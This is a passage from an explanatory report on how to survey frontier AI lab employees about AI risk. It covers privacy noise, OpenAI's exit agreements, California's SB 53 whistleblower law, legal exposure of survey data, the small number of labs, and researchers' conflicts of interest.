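
The researchers choose ε, and a smaller value gives more protection. When ε is 1, changing one person's answer can make a published figure at most about 2.7 times as likely. The typical noise in an average is then 0.1 points for a group of 1,000 and 10 points for a team of ten. The method therefore protects lab-wide averages with little loss of accuracy but makes averages for small teams useless. If the researchers publish ten figures about the same people, each figure needs up to ten times as much noise to keep the same overall protection.

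### OpenAI's exit agreements

Even a perfectly anonymous survey may ask people to say things they have promised not to. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it. According to the passage quoted by Futurism, people who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested shares. Those shares were probably worth millions of dollars.

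Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. A second Vox story cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. Business Insider reported that the story included an April 2023 document with Altman's signature, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* adds that other senior executives had signed such documents. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares or enforce the ban on criticism, and said it would remove the ban from its standard exit paperwork.

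A former employee who began to criticise OpenAI that summer may therefore have held the same beliefs for years. A researcher could use the episode as a natural experiment on reported belief by comparing what former OpenAI employees wrote about AI risk before and after May 2024 with what former employees of other labs wrote in the same periods. If warnings became more common only among the OpenAI group, the agreements had probably kept people quiet. But the press coverage could also have encouraged people to speak, and there is no public list of who had signed.

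The safest survey for people still bound by an agreement asks only for probabilities, not reasons or unpublished results, and asks about AI in general instead of their employer. This leaves out some of the most useful information, such as whether staff expect their own lab's safeguards to work. A lab could let staff answer such questions by stating in writing that taking part does not break any agreement. Interviewers can let participants check their quotations before publication, as Field and colleagues did, although participants may then remove the frankest ones.

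### What California's whistleblower law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed into law on 29 September 2025, bars frontier AI labs from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and internal compliance officers as recipients of these reports, but not universities.

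The law also covers only certain information. According to *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025), it covers violations of its own rules and catastrophic risks, meaning threats that endanger 50 lives or could cause $1 billion in damage. CalMatters notes that an internal report about such a risk must concern a "specific and substantial danger" from the developer's activities. An engineer who tells a survey that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe is giving an opinion rather than evidence of a specific danger. The law also protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which excludes many of the people a survey would need.

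California's older whistleblower law covers all employees but would not help either. It protects reports of suspected lawbreaking made to the government or to someone with authority over the employee, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Survey respondents therefore have to rely on the researchers to protect their confidentiality and on whatever the lab has promised. A clause in employees' contracts forbidding retaliation and attempts by managers to identify respondents would be stronger than a statement in the survey invitation. But it wouldn't help an employee who was passed over for promotion and couldn't prove it was retaliation.

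The new law may also produce useful data. Large labs must provide an anonymous channel for covered employees to report concerns, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and give officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If labs published the number of reports, researchers could track how often staff act on their worries. But a rise might mean that staff were more worried, that more had gone wrong, or that staff trusted the channel more.

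### Lawsuits, share listings and privacy law

A lab's lawyers have a reason to advise against asking staff about catastrophe. If the lab runs the survey, the answers are company records, and a court could order the lab to produce them. Someone suing the lab after an accident would want to know how many of its engineers had considered the technology dangerous.

Courts can also force universities to release confidential research data. In 2011 US prosecutors, acting for British police, demanded Boston College's recorded interviews with former Northern Irish paramilitaries. The interviewers had promised to keep the recordings secret until the speakers died, but the courts made the college hand over some of them. In the United States, a federal certificate of confidentiality can protect the names of people in health-related research from such demands, but a study of beliefs about AI might not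 qualify. Researchers can destroy the key linking names to answers as soon as the last survey is complete, but they can't lawfully do so once a court has demanded it.

A stock-market listing creates a different problem, because under US securities rules a company preparing to sell shares must be careful about public statements that could look like advertising for them. This does not rule out research on staff. Anthropic published its staff poll and its employment study on 16 October 2026, less than four weeks before it launched the roadshow for its share sale on 10 November, according to its *Announcements*. The poll report states several times that employees' answers are not company plans or official forecasts. Publishing a high average estimate of extinction risk in the same weeks would have been more awkward, since investors might have asked whether the prospectus fully described the danger.

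Researchers can collect answers while a lab is listing its shares and publish them later. But some answers may contain information that could move the share price, such as unreleased test results, so the researchers would have to agree not to trade the shares, and the survey should avoid questions about products.

Data-protection law in Europe treats political opinions and philosophical beliefs as especially sensitive. In 2009 a British employment appeal tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change could count as a philosophical belief under discrimination law, so a conviction that AI threatens humanity might count too. Coded answers remain personal data as long as someone can use a key to link them to names. Consent given to an employer is legally doubtful because employees may feel unable to refuse, so the university should ask for consent itself. It should also let people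 withdraw, though each withdrawal adds to the missing answers.

### A handful of labs

Field and colleagues counted five frontier AI companies: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their cultures differ. Nolan describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, while Meta's chief executive has publicly attacked talk of AI doom. If most replies come from Anthropic, the average may reflect that company's culture more than the effect of working at a lab.

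Statisticians allow for this by treating each lab as one draw from the kinds of lab that could exist. Suppose labs' true averages vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and individuals within a lab vary with a standard deviation of 20 (assumed figures). If *k* labs each supply *m* replies, the standard error of the overall average, its typical error due to chance, is:

Standard error = √(5² / *k* + 20² / (*k* × *m*))

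With five labs and 100 replies from each, this is 2.4 points. Collecting 10,000 replies from each lab would reduce it only to 2.2, while adding five labs with 100 replies each would reduce it to 1.7.

The calculation matters a great deal for a claim that working at a frontier lab makes people less worried, because that claim should also hold at other labs. It matters less for describing what staff at these five companies believe now, because the five are then the whole population.

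Researchers can compare people within each lab and check whether the results point the same way across labs. But if the job had no effect and each lab's result was equally likely to point up or down, all five labs' results would still agree about 6% of the time. Researchers could include more labs from China and other countries, but employees there may differ in how freely they can speak, and translated questions may not mean quite the same thing.

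### When AI changes faster than the staff do

Changes in answers over a two-year panel survey may reflect AI news from those two years. The 5-point rise in the share of US adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 took about five weeks, and happened before Sacher and colleagues had published the August figures. But the US growth rate for 2030 implied by the median answer rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%.

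A comparison group removes the effect of shared news only if researchers survey both groups at the same time. Anthropic came fairly close, polling staff from 9 to 12 August and the public from 11 to 23 August. But if an important model had come out on 15 August, most of the public respondents would have answered after its release, and all of the staff before it.

A rolling survey is better for measuring the effect of sudden news. The researchers divide the panel at random into 12 groups and survey one each week, so everyone answers about once a quarter. After a news event, they compare the groups that answered just before it with those that answered just after. With a panel of 300 people, though, only 25 answer each week, and each week's average has a standard error of 4 points, so the survey would detect only large changes. Frequent surveys also tire people out, which lowers the response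 rate.

Questions about a fixed date also change between survey rounds. A question about 2030 is about four years ahead in 2026 but only two in 2028, so a person's answer can change even if their view of AI has not. Researchers could also ask about the next four years in every round. Neither version solves a deeper problem: influence may take five years to develop, and by then the job, the lab and the technology may have little in common with those in the first survey.

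### Researchers with views of their own

Many of the people who study beliefs about AI risk have a stake in the answer. Field and colleagues did their research through a training programme for AI safety researchers. The president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute helped survey an audience about his own talk. Anthropic's poll report has two university professors among its five authors, the economists Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, but Korinek also sits on an economic advisory council for the company.

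Research tools can also create a conflict of interest. Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's model, to classify interviewees' positions on some questions, although Anthropic was one of the labs they were studying. They removed names from the transcripts first. Having people or a rival's model classify the same transcripts would show whether the choice of tool affected the results.

None of this means that anyone cheated. The danger is that honest researchers have many reasonable ways to analyse the same data. In the applicant panel, they could use either of two comparison groups, measure change in points or in odds, choose among three wordings of the question, and include or exclude people who quit. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2, or 24 analyses. If the job had no effect and the 24 results were independent, the chance that at least one would look statistically significant is:

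1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

The analyses overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above the 5% a reader would assume. A researcher who expects labs to corrupt people's judgement could find an analysis that shows this and sincerely think it was the best one.

Registering the analysis in advance limits researchers' freedom to choose it after seeing the answers. Before collecting any answers, the researchers publish the main question, the comparison group, the date of the final survey and their rules for missing answers. They should also say which result would count against each explanation. A sceptic and a worried researcher could write the plan together and record what each expects to find. The data centre could label the groups A and B until the two researchers have finished the analysis, so that neither knows which group joined the lab.

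Funders could help by paying for the study before anyone knows the result and giving up any say over publication. But they still choose which studies to pay for. An organisation that suspects that money makes people complacent will probably fund research on employees' shares before research on whether academics underestimate the risk.

Researchers also can't foresee everything that will happen at a lab when they register a plan. A plan written for Anthropic's staff in early 2026 could not have included the dates when employees would be able to sell their shares. The researchers could still add a comparison based on those dates later, as long as they labelled it as unplanned and repeated it at the next lab to list its shares.
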